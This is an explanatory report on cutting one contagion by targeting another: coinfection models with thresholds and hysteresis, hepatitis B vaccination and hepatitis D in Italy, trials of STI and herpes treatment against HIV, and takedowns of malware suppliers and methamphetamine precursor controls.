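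This feedback can start an epidemic even when the reproduction number of each disease is below 1, provided that enough people start out infected. If C is 15 and 0.5% of the population starts with one of the diseases, the threshold reproduction number is about 0.79 (Khazaee and Ghanbarnejad, 2021, *Effects of measures on phase transitions in two cooperative susceptible-infectious-recovered dynamics*). If only 0.01% starts infected, the threshold is close to 1. A health service that has kept the reproduction number at 0.9 could therefore avoid an epidemic if there are few imported cases, but face a large one if there are many. It would also get little warning, because the small outbreaks that usually appear near a threshold are absent.

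The jumps do not occur in every population. In preliminary simulations, Chen and colleagues found them on random networks and on two-dimensional grids where infections could travel far enough, but not on two- or three-dimensional grids where people infect only their near neighbours.

Vaccination can remove the jump as well as raise the threshold. Khazaee and Ghanbarnejad add a vaccine against both diseases to the model. In their example with C at 15, vaccinating 1% of the fully susceptible people over the length of an average illness raises the threshold from 0.79 to about 0.9, and the epidemic grows gradually above it. If the vaccination rate instead rises and falls with the number of infected people, it can still remove the jump, but the threshold at that point is only 0.83, so waiting for cases before vaccinating loses much of the protection.

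### Why ending an established pair can take a deeper cut

Diseases that leave survivors immune eventually run out of people to infect. Diseases that people can catch repeatedly may persist, and Chen, Ghanbarnejad and Brockmann (2016), in *Fundamental properties of cooperative contagion processes*, model two of these. Anyone who currently has one disease is C times as susceptible to the other. Starting from a few cases, the pair spreads only if the reproduction number R of each disease, measured without the other, is above 1. Once both are common, they persist until R falls below

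R_e = 2√(C − 1)/C

when C is more than 2. If C is 10, this lower threshold is 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1, the population can remain free of both diseases or have high levels of both, depending on its history. Such dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. It arises because, when both diseases are common, an infected person meets many people who already have the other disease and are therefore easy to infect.

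Suppose that R is 1.2 for both diseases and C is 10. Cutting R by 17% before the diseases arrive would prevent an epidemic, but ending an established one takes a 50% cut. The formulas also imply that a programme could look like a failure shortly before it succeeds. A 45% cut lowers the share of people with each disease only from 85% to 56%. When the cut is just short of 50%, a third of the population still has each disease, and a slightly larger cut makes both collapse.

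By the same equations, two diseases that help each other equally but spread at different rates can persist together only if the product of their reproduction numbers is at least R_e², which is 0.36 in this example. If both numbers are 0.9, a health service can end the pair by cutting each number by a third or either one by 56%. The service can target either disease, so it no longer makes sense to call one of them upstream. This rule assumes that neither disease can survive alone. A disease with a reproduction number above 1 would remain after the other had gone.

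*Diversity of hysteresis in a fully cooperative coinfection model* (Rodríguez, Liang and Juang, 2017) adds the possibility that people with both diseases are more contagious than people with one. This makes hysteresis more likely. If people with both diseases are twice as contagious to people with neither, any C above 1 is enough for hysteresis. In some versions of the model, cutting transmission makes both diseases drop abruptly to a low level instead of disappearing. That outcome did not appear in simulations on a random network of about 16,000 people, but the epidemic did start at a higher transmission probability than the one at which it ended.

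Geography can widen the gap further. In *Pattern dynamics of interacting contagions* (2018), infections that form uneven spatial patterns survive at reproduction numbers too low to sustain them in an evenly mixed population.

### One-way help and negative feedback

One-way help alone does not produce any of this. When Lamata-Otín and colleagues let the first infection help the second but not vice versa, the jumps disappeared, leaving gradual outbreaks like those in Newman and Ferrario's model.

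The exception is when the first process itself spreads abruptly, as a behaviour might if people are more willing to adopt it when many others have. In one example, the pressure to conform is so strong that the behaviour, when it persists, involves at least a third of the population. If the behaviour makes people at least 1.75 times as susceptible to a disease whose reproduction number is 0.8, the disease appears and disappears abruptly with the behaviour. Controlling the behaviour then has a large effect on the disease, but only after it pushes the behaviour past its tipping point.

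Feedback can also be negative. When people stop worrying about an infection, they take fewer precautions and it spreads, until the new cases make them worry again. Lamata-Otín and colleagues model this as two processes, where the first helps the second and the second blocks the first. If the second process can persist by itself, strong enough help from the first turns abrupt changes in both into gradual ones.

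Negative feedback complicates downstream control. In the model, when a disease infects a third of the population, the threshold of the upstream process it blocks rises by half. Suppressing the disease directly would remove that barrier, so the upstream process could spread more easily. In the precautions example, a successful treatment programme could make people careless again.

A second disease can affect the first even when it depends completely on the first. *A time scales approach to coinfection by opportunistic diseases* (Marvá, Venturino and Bravo de la Parra, 2014) models a fast-spreading disease that infects only people who currently have a slower one. People with both cannot recover from the slower disease until they have recovered from the faster one. If half of the people with the slower disease also have the faster one, coinfection halves the overall recovery rate from the slower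 disease. Treating the faster disease can therefore help to eliminate the slower one. But if coinfection is often fatal, the same treatment also gives people more time to pass on the slower disease, because they live longer.

### Why interactions are hard to infer from data

The theory is better developed than the evidence. In their 2025 review, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues treat several effects of mutual reinforcement as well established, including abrupt transitions and faster-than-exponential growth. Growth accelerates this way because people are more likely to encounter both contagions as each becomes more common. Clustering can also speed up the spread by keeping the two contagions close together. In a network without triangles, they may spread along different branches and not meet again for a long time.

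Detecting such an interaction in a real population is much harder. Two infections often occur in the same people because both are common in the same places or social groups, so co-occurrence alone does not show that either helps the other. Records of the order in which individuals caught their infections would be more informative, but they are scarce. Models of many contagions also quickly become unmanageable. With ten infections, each either present or absent, a person can be in any of 1,024 states.

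Case counts for a single disease can also be misleading. Faster-than-exponential growth looks like a rise in the disease's own transmission rate, so an observer might blame a new strain when the cause is a second infection. The review gives a similar example from social media, where someone may share a post because many friends liked it or because they had earlier shared a related one.

*Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models* (Hébert-Dufresne, Simon and Kiss, 2026) reduces several kinds of epidemic model to one equation, in which the rate of infection per case depends on how common the disease is. An epidemic emerges gradually if this rate falls as the disease spreads, and abruptly if it rises. For two infections that help each other equally and last equally long, the rate rises when each makes people more than twice as susceptible to the other. But pressure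 from groups of contacts, or people dropping infected contacts and forming new ones, can produce the same rise. Near the threshold, researchers cannot use total case numbers, however accurate, to tell these mechanisms apart. This matters for upstream control because suppressing a second infection will not help if group pressure is the cause.

### Estimating ε, R2 and feedback

Before choosing an upstream intervention, a health service therefore needs to estimate ε from data on individuals, by comparing how often people with and without the first infection catch the second when their exposure is similar. The estimate has to be fairly precise. Gibson and colleagues cite evidence that women with schistosomiasis are three to six times as likely to contract HIV, which puts ε between 1/3 and 1/6. By the one-line test, eliminating a facilitator of that strength would be enough for any R2 below 3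 if ε is 1/3, and for any R2 below 6 if ε is 1/6.

R2 is harder to observe, because it describes a population in which everyone has had the first infection. A health service can instead start from the second disease's current reproduction number, which equals R2[S1 + ε(1 − S1)]. Eliminating the first infection would reduce that number by the fraction

S1(1 − ε)/[S1 + ε(1 − S1)]

How much eliminating a first infection reduces a second disease depends on how common the first infection is, as well as how much it raises susceptibility to the second. Marvá and colleagues quote a World Health Organization figure that people with HIV are about 30 times as likely to develop tuberculosis. If a first infection makes people 30 times as susceptible, eliminating it lowers the second disease's reproduction number by 22% when 1% of the population has the first infection, and by 85% when 20% has it.

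To detect feedback, the health service has to measure whether treating the second infection changes how often people catch, pass on or recover from the first. If the infections reinforce each other strongly, acting early matters more, because a cut large enough to prevent an epidemic may be too small to end one. If the second infection suppresses the first, the service should plan for the first to spread more easily once treatment for the second begins to work.

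## Trials of treating one infection to prevent another

The hepatitis D virus cannot spread without hepatitis B, and new cases of hepatitis D almost disappeared in Italy after the country began vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B in 1991. HIV, by contrast, can spread without other sexually transmitted infections (STIs), although they appear to make it easier to catch and pass on. Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa ran ten randomised trials of treating other STIs to prevent HIV, and only the first found a significant effect.

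### Why hepatitis D needs hepatitis B

Hepatitis D has a very small genome that encodes a single protein. A liver cell's own enzymes copy that genome, but the virus cannot make the outer coat it needs to leave the cell and enter another. It uses the coat protein of hepatitis B, called the *surface antigen*.

*Towards HDV Elimination Through HBV Vaccination* (Batbold, Dashdorj and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 95% of people who catch hepatitis B and hepatitis D at the same time clear both viruses, but more than 90% of people who already carry hepatitis B when they catch hepatitis D develop a lasting infection with both. Long-term carriers of hepatitis B are therefore the main reservoir for hepatitis D.

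The hepatitis B vaccine prevents both hepatitis B and hepatitis D because it contains the surface antigen and trains the immune system to attack it. It also gradually reduces the number of hepatitis B carriers among whom hepatitis D can spread.

### Italy after 1991

Italy first offered the hepatitis B vaccine in 1983 to groups at high risk, such as health workers, people who injected drugs and babies whose mothers were carriers. Such programmes had little or no effect on hepatitis B in the wider population, according to Romanò and Zanetti (2022), in *Hepatitis B Vaccination*. In 1991 Italy made vaccination compulsory for all infants and, for the first 12 years, all 12-year-olds. Coverage soon reached about 95%, and by the end of 2021 the programme had immunised more than 25 million people.

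*Changing Pattern of HDV Infection in Italy Over 40 Years* (Caviglia and Stroffolini, 2026) reports that new acute cases of hepatitis D fell from 3.2 to 0.04 per million people a year between 1987 and 2019, while acute hepatitis B fell from 180 to 3.9 per million. Hepatitis B thus fell 46-fold and hepatitis D 80-fold, which fits Newman and Ferrario's prediction that the dependent disease declines proportionally more. The 80-fold figure is imprecise, though, because the 2019 rate amounts to only two or three cases of hepatitis D a year in the whole country.

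Surveys of hepatitis B carriers give a less dramatic picture. Caviglia and Stroffolini list seven national surveys that tested carriers for antibodies to hepatitis D, which show a past or present infection:

| Survey | Carriers tested | Share with hepatitis D antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 822 | 24.6% |
| 1992 | 1,556 | 23.4% |
| 1997 | 990 | 14.4% |
| 2000 | 834 | 8.3% |
| 2008 | 887 | 9.7% |
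| 2017 | 513 | 11.9% |
| 2020 | 786 | 9.9% |

Batbold and colleagues put the share at about 3.2% "in recent years", but none of these surveys found a share that low. The 1983 figure also covers only carriers with liver disease. Among carriers without symptoms, the share was 7.1%.

The dates are also the years the surveys were published, not the years they were carried out. *How Hepatitis D Virus Can Hinder the Control of Hepatitis B Virus* (Xiridou, Borkent-Raven and colleagues, 2009) places the fall from 23% to 8% between 1987 and 1997. By 1997, compulsory vaccination had reached only children up to about 6 and teenagers between 12 and 18. The average person with hepatitis D in the 1992 survey was 38, so vaccinating children can't have directly caused most of that fall.

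Caviglia and Stroffolini also credit better living conditions and greater public awareness, and Xiridou and colleagues add the precautions people took against HIV. In the 1992 survey, carriers who injected drugs had about 8 times the odds of having hepatitis D, and those who lived with an infected person had about 13 times the odds. By 2025, the share of patients who reported either risk had halved.

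The same question applies to Taiwan, which began vaccinating infants in 1984. The share of drug users with hepatitis B who also had hepatitis D fell from 91% in 1986 to 39% in 1997, when the oldest children in the programme were about 13. Vaccination is a much better explanation for the later decline in Italy, where hepatitis D has almost stopped infecting younger people born in the country. But Italy had no unvaccinated comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much of the decline vaccination caused.

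The share of hepatitis B carriers who also have hepatitis D has not fallen since 2000, partly because the surveys still include people who caught it decades ago. Between the 1992 and 2025 surveys, the average age of people with hepatitis D rose from 38 to 55, and the proportion with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) rose from 36% to 63%.

Migration also brings in new carriers. Migrants made up 13% of people with hepatitis D in the 2017 survey and 38% in the 2025 one, and most of them came from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They are unlikely to infect many people born in Italy, since most younger Italians are immune. But a third of the migrants with recent acute infections reported high-risk sexual contact, and Caviglia and Stroffolini believe they caught the disease in Italy. A country that has nearly eliminated a prerequisite infection among its own residents may therefore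 still need to test and vaccinate new arrivals.

High recorded coverage is not always enough either. Mongolia has vaccinated infants against hepatitis B since 1991, and about 87% of young children now receive the third dose. But Batbold and colleagues cite a study suggesting that winter transport had frozen and damaged vaccines in rural areas. Children who received all three doses in winter were more than twice as likely to become infected. About 61% of the country's hepatitis B carriers have antibodies to hepatitis D, and no one has yet measured how much the programme has reduced that figure.

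### How hepatitis D can hinder control of hepatitis B

Hepatitis D depends completely on hepatitis B, but it also changes how hepatitis B spreads. Xiridou and colleagues modelled this for sexual transmission among men who have sex with men. In their main scenario, men with both viruses pass on hepatitis B about 30% less easily than men with hepatitis B alone, but are five times as likely to become long-term carriers (about half do in the model, compared with a tenth).

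The balance between these effects depends on how easily hepatitis D spreads. If it spreads slowly, it mostly reaches men who are already long-term carriers and makes them less infectious, so hepatitis B becomes less common. If it spreads quickly, it reaches many men in the first months of hepatitis B, when most would otherwise have recovered, and turns them into carriers. Hepatitis B then becomes more common than it would have been without hepatitis D.

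This can raise the target for upstream control. The model has one reproduction number for hepatitis B alone and another for the two viruses together. When hepatitis D halved the infectiousness of hepatitis B, reducing the hepatitis B number below 1 eliminated both diseases. When hepatitis D did not reduce infectiousness, hepatitis B could persist even with its own number below 1, because men with both viruses each still infected more than one other man.

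Getting both reproduction numbers below 1 was not always enough. When hepatitis B's own number was between about 0.73 and 0.80, the outcome depended on how common the disease was at the start. In one example, it either died out or settled at nearly 10% of the population. The same kind of hysteresis occurs when two infections reinforce each other.

Upstream control can still work. In a simulated population where both viruses were established, cutting the infectiousness of long-term hepatitis B by 40% eliminated both, and hepatitis D disappeared much sooner. Where hepatitis D was common, a 20% cut reduced hepatitis B more at first but less in the long run.

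The results are tentative because researchers know little about how hepatitis D spreads, and the model assumes random mixing. The model also leaves out vaccination, which should lower both reproduction numbers by the same proportion because a vaccinated person can catch neither virus. The larger of the two numbers would then determine the minimum coverage needed.

### Why researchers expected other infections to drive HIV

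HIV is hard to transmit. Infection through vaginal sex takes hundreds of exposures on average, according to *Sexually transmitted infections and HIV in the era of antiretroviral treatment* (Cohen, Council and Chen, 2019). Researchers therefore looked for what could explain its rapid spread in sub-Saharan Africa, and other STIs were an obvious candidate. Sores from STIs break the skin, and inflammation attracts the immune cells that HIV infects. Men with HIV have more of the virus in their semen if they also have gonorrhoea, and antibiotics lower the level after several weeks.

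Three meta-analyses, which pooled the results of many studies comparing people with and without STIs, also found that STIs raise the risk of HIV transmission two- to fourfold. Much of the later research concerned herpes simplex virus type 2, the main cause of genital herpes, because it is so common. Between 60% and 90% of people with HIV also have it.

To estimate how much HIV an infection like herpes causes, epidemiologists calculate a *population-attributable fraction*, the share of new cases that would not occur if nobody had the risk factor. If a fraction *p* of the population has the risk factor, and it multiplies the rate of new cases by RR, then

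PAF = *p*(RR − 1) / [1 + *p*(RR − 1)]

Suppose half the population has herpes, and herpes triples the rate of HIV infection from 1 to 3 per 100 people a year. Among 200 people there would be four new HIV infections a year, three of them in people with herpes. If nobody had herpes there would be two, so the attributable fraction is 50%. If RR equals 1/ε, eliminating a first infection lowers the reproduction number in the one-line test by the same fraction. When researchers adjust for other differences between people, they usually calculate the attributable fraction by multiplying (RR − 1)/RR by the share of new cases who have the risk factor.

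In *Effect of HSV-2 on population-level trends in HIV incidence in Uganda*, Biraro, Kamali and colleagues (2013) applied the method to about 10,000 villagers followed between 1990 and 2007. After adjustment for factors such as age and marital status, men who already had herpes caught HIV at 3.0 times the rate of men without it, and for women the ratio was 3.7. The attributable fractions were about 60% for men and 70% for women.

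These fractions are meaningful only if herpes causes the extra HIV infections. People with many partners are more likely to catch both viruses, and statistical adjustment may not remove this bias completely. Biraro and colleagues also found no clear link between trends in herpes and HIV. The share of women with herpes fell from 62% in the early 1990s to 51% in the last years of the study, but women's rate of new HIV infections did not clearly fall. HIV rates changed too little for this to be a strong test. A randomised trial can test causation better because chance decides who receives treatment.

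### Mwanza and the trials that followed

The first such trial, published in 1995, took place in the Mwanza region of Tanzania. Researchers randomly chose one community in each of six matched pairs to receive better STI services, with trained staff, regular supervision and a reliable supply of drugs. The other communities kept their existing clinics until the trial ended. The rate of new HIV infections was 38% lower in the communities with better services.

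None of the next nine trials found a statistically significant reduction in HIV infections. *Rush to judgment* (Stillwaggon and Sawers, 2015) reviews all ten trials. In the Rakai district of Uganda, researchers gave antibiotics to everyone in some communities every ten months, and in others referred people with symptoms for free treatment. In Nairobi, some sex workers took an antibiotic each month and others took a placebo, but all were screened every six months and treated for symptoms. Two trials, one in Masaka, Uganda, and one in eastern Zimbabwe, combined better clinics with health education. Of the remaining five, one treated pregnant women in Rakai, one examined sex workers in Abidjan more often, and three tried to suppress herpes.

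The herpes trials are the most informative because they had placebo groups and targeted a single infection. All three used 400 mg of the antiviral drug acyclovir twice a day. *Effect of herpes simplex suppression on incidence of HIV among women* (2008) tested it on women working in bars and other recreational facilities in Tanzania. *Effect of aciclovir on HIV-1 acquisition* (2008) covered women in Africa and men who have sex with men in Peru and the United States. Everyone in these two trials had herpes but not HIV, and the trials tested whether the drug would stop them from catching HIV.

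The third trial tested whether acyclovir would stop people passing HIV on. Celum, Wald and colleagues (2010), in *Acyclovir and Transmission of HIV-1*, recruited 3,408 heterosexual couples at 14 African sites. In each couple, one partner had both HIV and herpes, and the other did not have HIV. The partner with both took acyclovir or a placebo for up to two years. Genetic sequencing linked 84 of the 132 new HIV infections to the study partner, and the main analysis counted only those 84.

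| Trial | Participants | New HIV infections (acyclovir / placebo) | Ratio of HIV rates (95% confidence interval) | Effect on herpes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 821 women | 27 / 28 | 1.08 (0.64–1.83) | Virus equally common in genital samples from both groups |
| Africa, Peru and the US | 3,172 women and men | 75 / 64 | 1.16 (0.83–1.62) | 63% fewer herpes ulcers |
| African couples | 3,408 couples | 41 / 43 | 0.92 (0.60–1.41) | 73% fewer herpes ulcers |

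A ratio below 1 favours acyclovir, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. The confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and all three intervals include 1.

### Why treatment showed no benefit

In Tanzania, acyclovir may not have suppressed herpes enough. According to *Long-term herpes treatment may reduce HIV infectivity*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, women who took at least 90% of their doses had a 42% lower HIV rate on acyclovir than on placebo. The numbers were small, though, so the difference may have been due to chance.

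Missed doses are unlikely to explain the couples trial's result, because participants took 96% of the pills they received. But ulcers may not be a good measure of suppression, because people also shed the herpes virus when they have no symptoms. *Daily acyclovir to decrease herpes simplex virus type 2 (HSV-2) transmission* reports on the 911 couples in this trial in which the partner without HIV also didn't have herpes. Acyclovir did not reduce the spread of herpes. The acyclovir group had 40 new herpes infections and the placebo group had 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

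Acyclovir also lowered the amount of HIV in the blood by about 44% (0.25 log10). Celum and colleagues conclude that preventing transmission probably takes a larger reduction. Cohen and colleagues mention a report that a higher dose of a related drug, valacyclovir, might reduce infectiousness more.

The stage of the epidemic may help explain why Mwanza differed from the later community trials. Early in an epidemic, HIV spreads mainly among people with many partners, who often have other STIs. Later, more of it spreads within stable couples, where other STIs are less common, so treating those STIs prevents a smaller share of HIV infections. This doesn't explain the herpes results, because those trials recruited people who already had herpes and measured HIV infections among them or their partners.

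Most of the trials also had less statistical power than planned, because fewer participants caught HIV than expected. Celum and colleagues designed the couples trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily have missed a modest one. About 3% of the partners with HIV had an ulcer when examined at enrolment. If only visible ulcers matter, and they raise the risk of passing on HIV fourfold, then by the formula above they would account for only 8% of transmission. Preventing 73% of them would reduce HIV infections by about 6%, which the trial had almost no chance of detecting.

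Low power is a less convincing explanation for the result of the trial in Africa, Peru and the US, whose confidence interval excludes reductions in HIV infections greater than 17%. Earlier studies had suggested that herpes doubles or triples the risk of catching HIV. If that extra risk had fallen by 63%, as the number of herpes ulcers did, HIV infections would have fallen by 31% to 42%. So either herpes causes less HIV than those studies suggested, or preventing ulcers does not remove most of the extra risk.

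The second possibility has some biological support. Cohen and colleagues think that inflammation probably continued without visible symptoms while people were taking acyclovir. If so, the treatment removed the visible symptoms but left much of what helps HIV. The trials can't distinguish this explanation from a weaker causal link, because they did not remove the inflammation.

Finally, the control groups benefited from taking part. After Mwanza, researchers could not ethically leave STIs untreated in the comparison group, and they also provided condoms and counselling. In the couples trial, the share of partners with HIV who reported unprotected sex in the previous month fell from 29% before enrolment to 7% during follow-up, with similar falls in both groups. This probably prevented many HIV infections, leaving fewer for acyclovir to prevent.

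### Do the trials refute the link?

Stillwaggon and Sawers object to reports that the trials showed STI treatment to be ineffective against HIV, mainly because the treatment and control groups received such similar care. The trials compared one way of providing STI treatment with another, and a trial can detect only the effect of the difference between its groups. If both groups receive effective treatment, HIV incidence may fall equally in both, and the result looks the same as if treatment had done nothing. Mwanza was the only trial with a large difference in care and the only one with a significant result.

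The planned differences between groups sometimes shrank further. In Masaka, some people attended meetings in neighbouring communities in a different group. In Zimbabwe, economic collapse caused shortages of fuel and medicine and ended the small-business loans meant to fund education and condom distribution.

The trials also left many other causes of genital sores and inflammation untreated. Each trial targeted either bacterial infections or herpes. In Rakai and Masaka, only about half of genital ulcers came from STIs. Roughly 125 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have the form of schistosomiasis that can damage the genitals, but none of the trials gave the drug that treats it. If several conditions help HIV spread, removing one may have an effect too small to detect.

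Half of the trials made only 5 to 12 random assignments each, because they assigned whole communities instead of individuals. Despite the trials' size, their groups could therefore easily have differed by chance. The Mwanza trial has the same weakness, since it randomised only six pairs of communities.

Stillwaggon and Sawers don't recommend more trials, because they expect the same ethical limits and overlapping infections to bias any new trial towards finding no effect. They argue that STI treatment is safe and worthwhile in itself, and that the other evidence is strong enough to justify spending HIV money on it. In their view, no programme of this kind could meet the standard of proof set by the trials.

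Stillwaggon and Sawers's case is strong for the trials that treated bacterial infections, because most of those trials barely changed how common STIs were. It is weaker for herpes. In the trial in Africa, Peru and the US, 31% of the African women in the control group received acyclovir at some point, which narrowed the contrast between the groups. But a large difference in ulcers remained, and in the couples trial doctors recorded 336 herpes ulcers in the placebo group and 92 in the acyclovir group. The observational studies that Stillwaggon and Sawers rely on also have the problem the trials were meant to solve, which is that people at high risk of one STI are usually at high risk of others.

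For a health service, the trials support a narrower conclusion, that more intensive STI treatment of the kinds tested has no reliably detectable effect on HIV where people already have condoms, counselling and treatment for symptoms. A facilitator can have a real effect and still be a poor target if the available treatment only partly removes it, or if other facilitators remain.

Acting directly on HIV has worked much better. Cohen and colleagues describe several studies in which suppressing the virus with antiretroviral drugs almost eliminated transmission, even though other STIs were common. One followed 888 couples who had sex without condoms while the partner with HIV was taking the drugs. No one caught HIV from their partner when the drugs had suppressed the virus. The study's continuation also found no transmission between partners, in about 76,000 acts of anal sex without condoms among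 779 male couples, although about a quarter of the men caught another STI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have made other STIs more common, because people are less afraid of HIV.

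## Cutting off supplies in malware, drug and spam markets

Criminals, unlike viruses, plan around restrictions. They may find another supplier, change their product or move abroad, so a measure that would stop a disease may only hinder a market. Police, regulators and companies have cut off supplies to ransomware gangs, methamphetamine producers and online shops advertised in spam. Most of these criminals found a replacement, which took anywhere from a few minutes to more than a year, and some gave up.

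### Malware that installs other malware

A criminal who wants access to other people's computers can pay someone else to infect them. Thomas, Huang and colleagues write in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* that internet crime increasingly depends on such specialist suppliers.

Emotet, a malicious program that first appeared in 2014, was one of the main sources of infected computers. The security company Sophos reported in 2019 that computers with Emotet routinely received other malware later. In a typical attack, Emotet delivered TrickBot, which stole passwords, and TrickBot then delivered Ryuk, a form of *ransomware*, which locks victims' files until they pay.

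Emotet was a facilitator of ransomware as a whole rather than a prerequisite, because gangs could also buy access from its competitors or log in with stolen passwords. It was a strict prerequisite only for gangs that had no other way into victims' networks.

In January 2021, police took over the infrastructure that Emotet's operators used to control infected computers. The takeover followed a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Emotet returned that November, and its operators rebuilt it partly by installing it on computers that already had TrickBot. TrickBot, the downstream malware, had helped to restore Emotet, the upstream one. In epidemic models, this kind of feedback makes an established pair of infections harder to eliminate.

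Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in May 2024, targets many suppliers at once, so a gang that loses one supplier should find it harder to switch to another. In the first action, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and shut down five malware families (Riehle, 2024, *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*).

Some of the suppliers came back. Bumblebee, one of the five families, was a target again in May 2025, along with TrickBot, DanaBot and groups that had replaced those shut down the year before (Securing Industry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*, 2025). DanaBot had also resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

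How a supplier organises its business also affects how much a takedown can achieve. In June 2026 police disrupted Amadey, which installs other malware, and StealC, which steals passwords. CyberInsider reports that the security company ESET found 53 separate groups of servers for Amadey and 73 for StealC, because customers ran their own. Police therefore had no single system to take over, and any customer whose servers they missed could carry on.

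Operations against suppliers can also give police evidence against their customers. After the first Endgame action, investigators used a seized database to identify customers of the Smokeloader network and detained several of them, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. A gang can replace a supplier more easily than it can replace a member in prison, so the arrests may have a longer effect than the takedown.

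It is unclear how much ransomware any of this prevented, because the published totals mostly count servers, domains, arrests and seized money rather than the effect on victims. In May 2025, for example, police took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued 20 international arrest warrants, according to Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again* (2025).

Infection counts come closer to measuring the harm, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison. Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame*. Many computers were therefore still infected two years after Endgame began, though there might have been more without it.

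A convincing estimate would be hard to produce. Many victims never report an attack, and ransomware gangs form and break up for reasons of their own. Malware also crosses borders so easily that researchers can't use countries outside the operation as a comparison group.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

Most recipes for methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. The other ingredients have many substitutes, but these two chemicals are close to a strict prerequisite. Their supply is also highly concentrated, because making them requires large industrial plants. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Oregonian newspaper, puts the number of these factories at nine worldwide.

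In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | tripled |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | −55% |
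| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% |
| Property and violent crime | no substantial fall |

The effects were large but mostly temporary, and the market had nearly recovered within 18 months. If hospital admissions halved at once and then returned steadily to normal over those 18 months, the disruption prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. This is a considerable benefit for one operation, but far less than a permanent halving would bring.

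The crime result also shows that restricting a supply can reduce one harm without reducing another. Either methamphetamine use caused less theft and violence than the authorities believed, or some effect of the shortage, such as higher prices, offset the benefit.

The study relies mainly on changes over time because the shortage affected the whole market, leaving no similar place with normal supplies to compare it with. The initial drop was so large and abrupt that coincidence is unlikely to explain it. The recovery is harder to interpret. Producers may have found new sources of the chemicals, but other changes in the market or in drug policy could also have contributed.

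The market also did not return to its old state everywhere. The National Drug Intelligence Center's *California Central District Drug Threat Assessment* (2001) reports that in the federal court district that includes Los Angeles, purity dropped significantly between 1997 and 1999 and prices rose, before purity slowly began to recover.

### Restricting cold medicines

Over the same years, Congress kept tightening its controls, and each time producers switched to a source that remained unregulated. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 law extended controls to ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the rules on large sales but exempted medicines in blister packs. Many producers ended up extracting the chemicals from ordinary cold medicines.

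Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of these medicines, and a federal law then covered the whole country. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought, typically to 3.6 grams a day, and keep the products out of reach. Most states also required customers to show identification, and many made shops record each purchase.

Because states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare changes in states that had just introduced restrictions with changes in the same months in states that had not. They needed this comparison because the number of labs that police found was already falling nationally before most of the laws took effect. Simply comparing 2004 with 2007 would have attributed a fall of more than half to the laws.

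| Measure | Estimated effect of the state laws |
|---|---|
| All labs discovered | −36% |
| Labs making under 2 ounces at a time | −32% |
| Labs making 2 to 8 ounces | −54% |
| Larger labs | −22% (not statistically significant) |
| Production capacity within the state | −26% |
| Price per gram (average $49) | between −$1.83 and +$2.89 (not significant) |
| Purity | 7–10% higher (weak evidence) |
| Positive drug tests at work | no detectable change |
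| Positive drug tests in hospital | no detectable change |
| Arrests for possession or sale | no detectable change |

The laws clearly reduced local production. The true reduction may be slightly larger than 36%, because police sometimes visited people whose names kept appearing in the purchase records and so may have found a greater share of the remaining labs. The lab count did not recover during the first year. But the drug did not become more expensive or weaker, and people seem to have used it as much as before.

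Dobkin and colleagues think imports are the likely explanation. Seizures of methamphetamine at the Mexican border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006, and Mexican authorities seized 35% more labs. The share of the drug from very large labs, mostly in Mexico, had fallen from 80% to 65% shortly before the state laws, and then returned to 80%.

However, the drug tests might have shown little change even if imports had not risen. American authorities estimated that in 2004 small and medium-sized domestic labs supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine used in the country, and that about 53% came across the Mexican border. All domestic labs together therefore supplied less than half, and a 26% cut in their capacity would have removed only about a tenth of the total. The workplace tests, the more precise of the two measures of use, can rule out a change of more than about 10%, so a loss of this size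 would have been near the limit of what they could detect.

Drug tests also miss reductions in each person's dose. A urine test usually detects methamphetamine for three to five days, and halving the dose shortens this by only 9 to 12 hours. Dobkin and colleagues accept that the laws may have affected too small a share of the supply, that imports may have increased, or both. The study shows that restricting cold medicines did not noticeably reduce methamphetamine use, but it can't show how much of the lost production importers replaced.

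The laws still had a benefit, because home labs produce toxic waste and can catch fire. They also burdened everyone who bought, sold or made cold medicine, and the study did not estimate that burden. A stricter law apparently did not solve the main problem. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker examined a law that made these medicines prescription-only and found fewer small labs but no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

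Substitution can also shift some production back to the United States. After Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, small American labs became more active again. They got the chemicals partly through groups of people who each bought cold medicine within the legal limit.

A restriction may also change who controls the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined the Czech Republic, where small producers had long dominated. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly change after regulation, but organised crime became more involved. The study looked at breaks in trends in one country, so it can't establish that regulation caused the shift.

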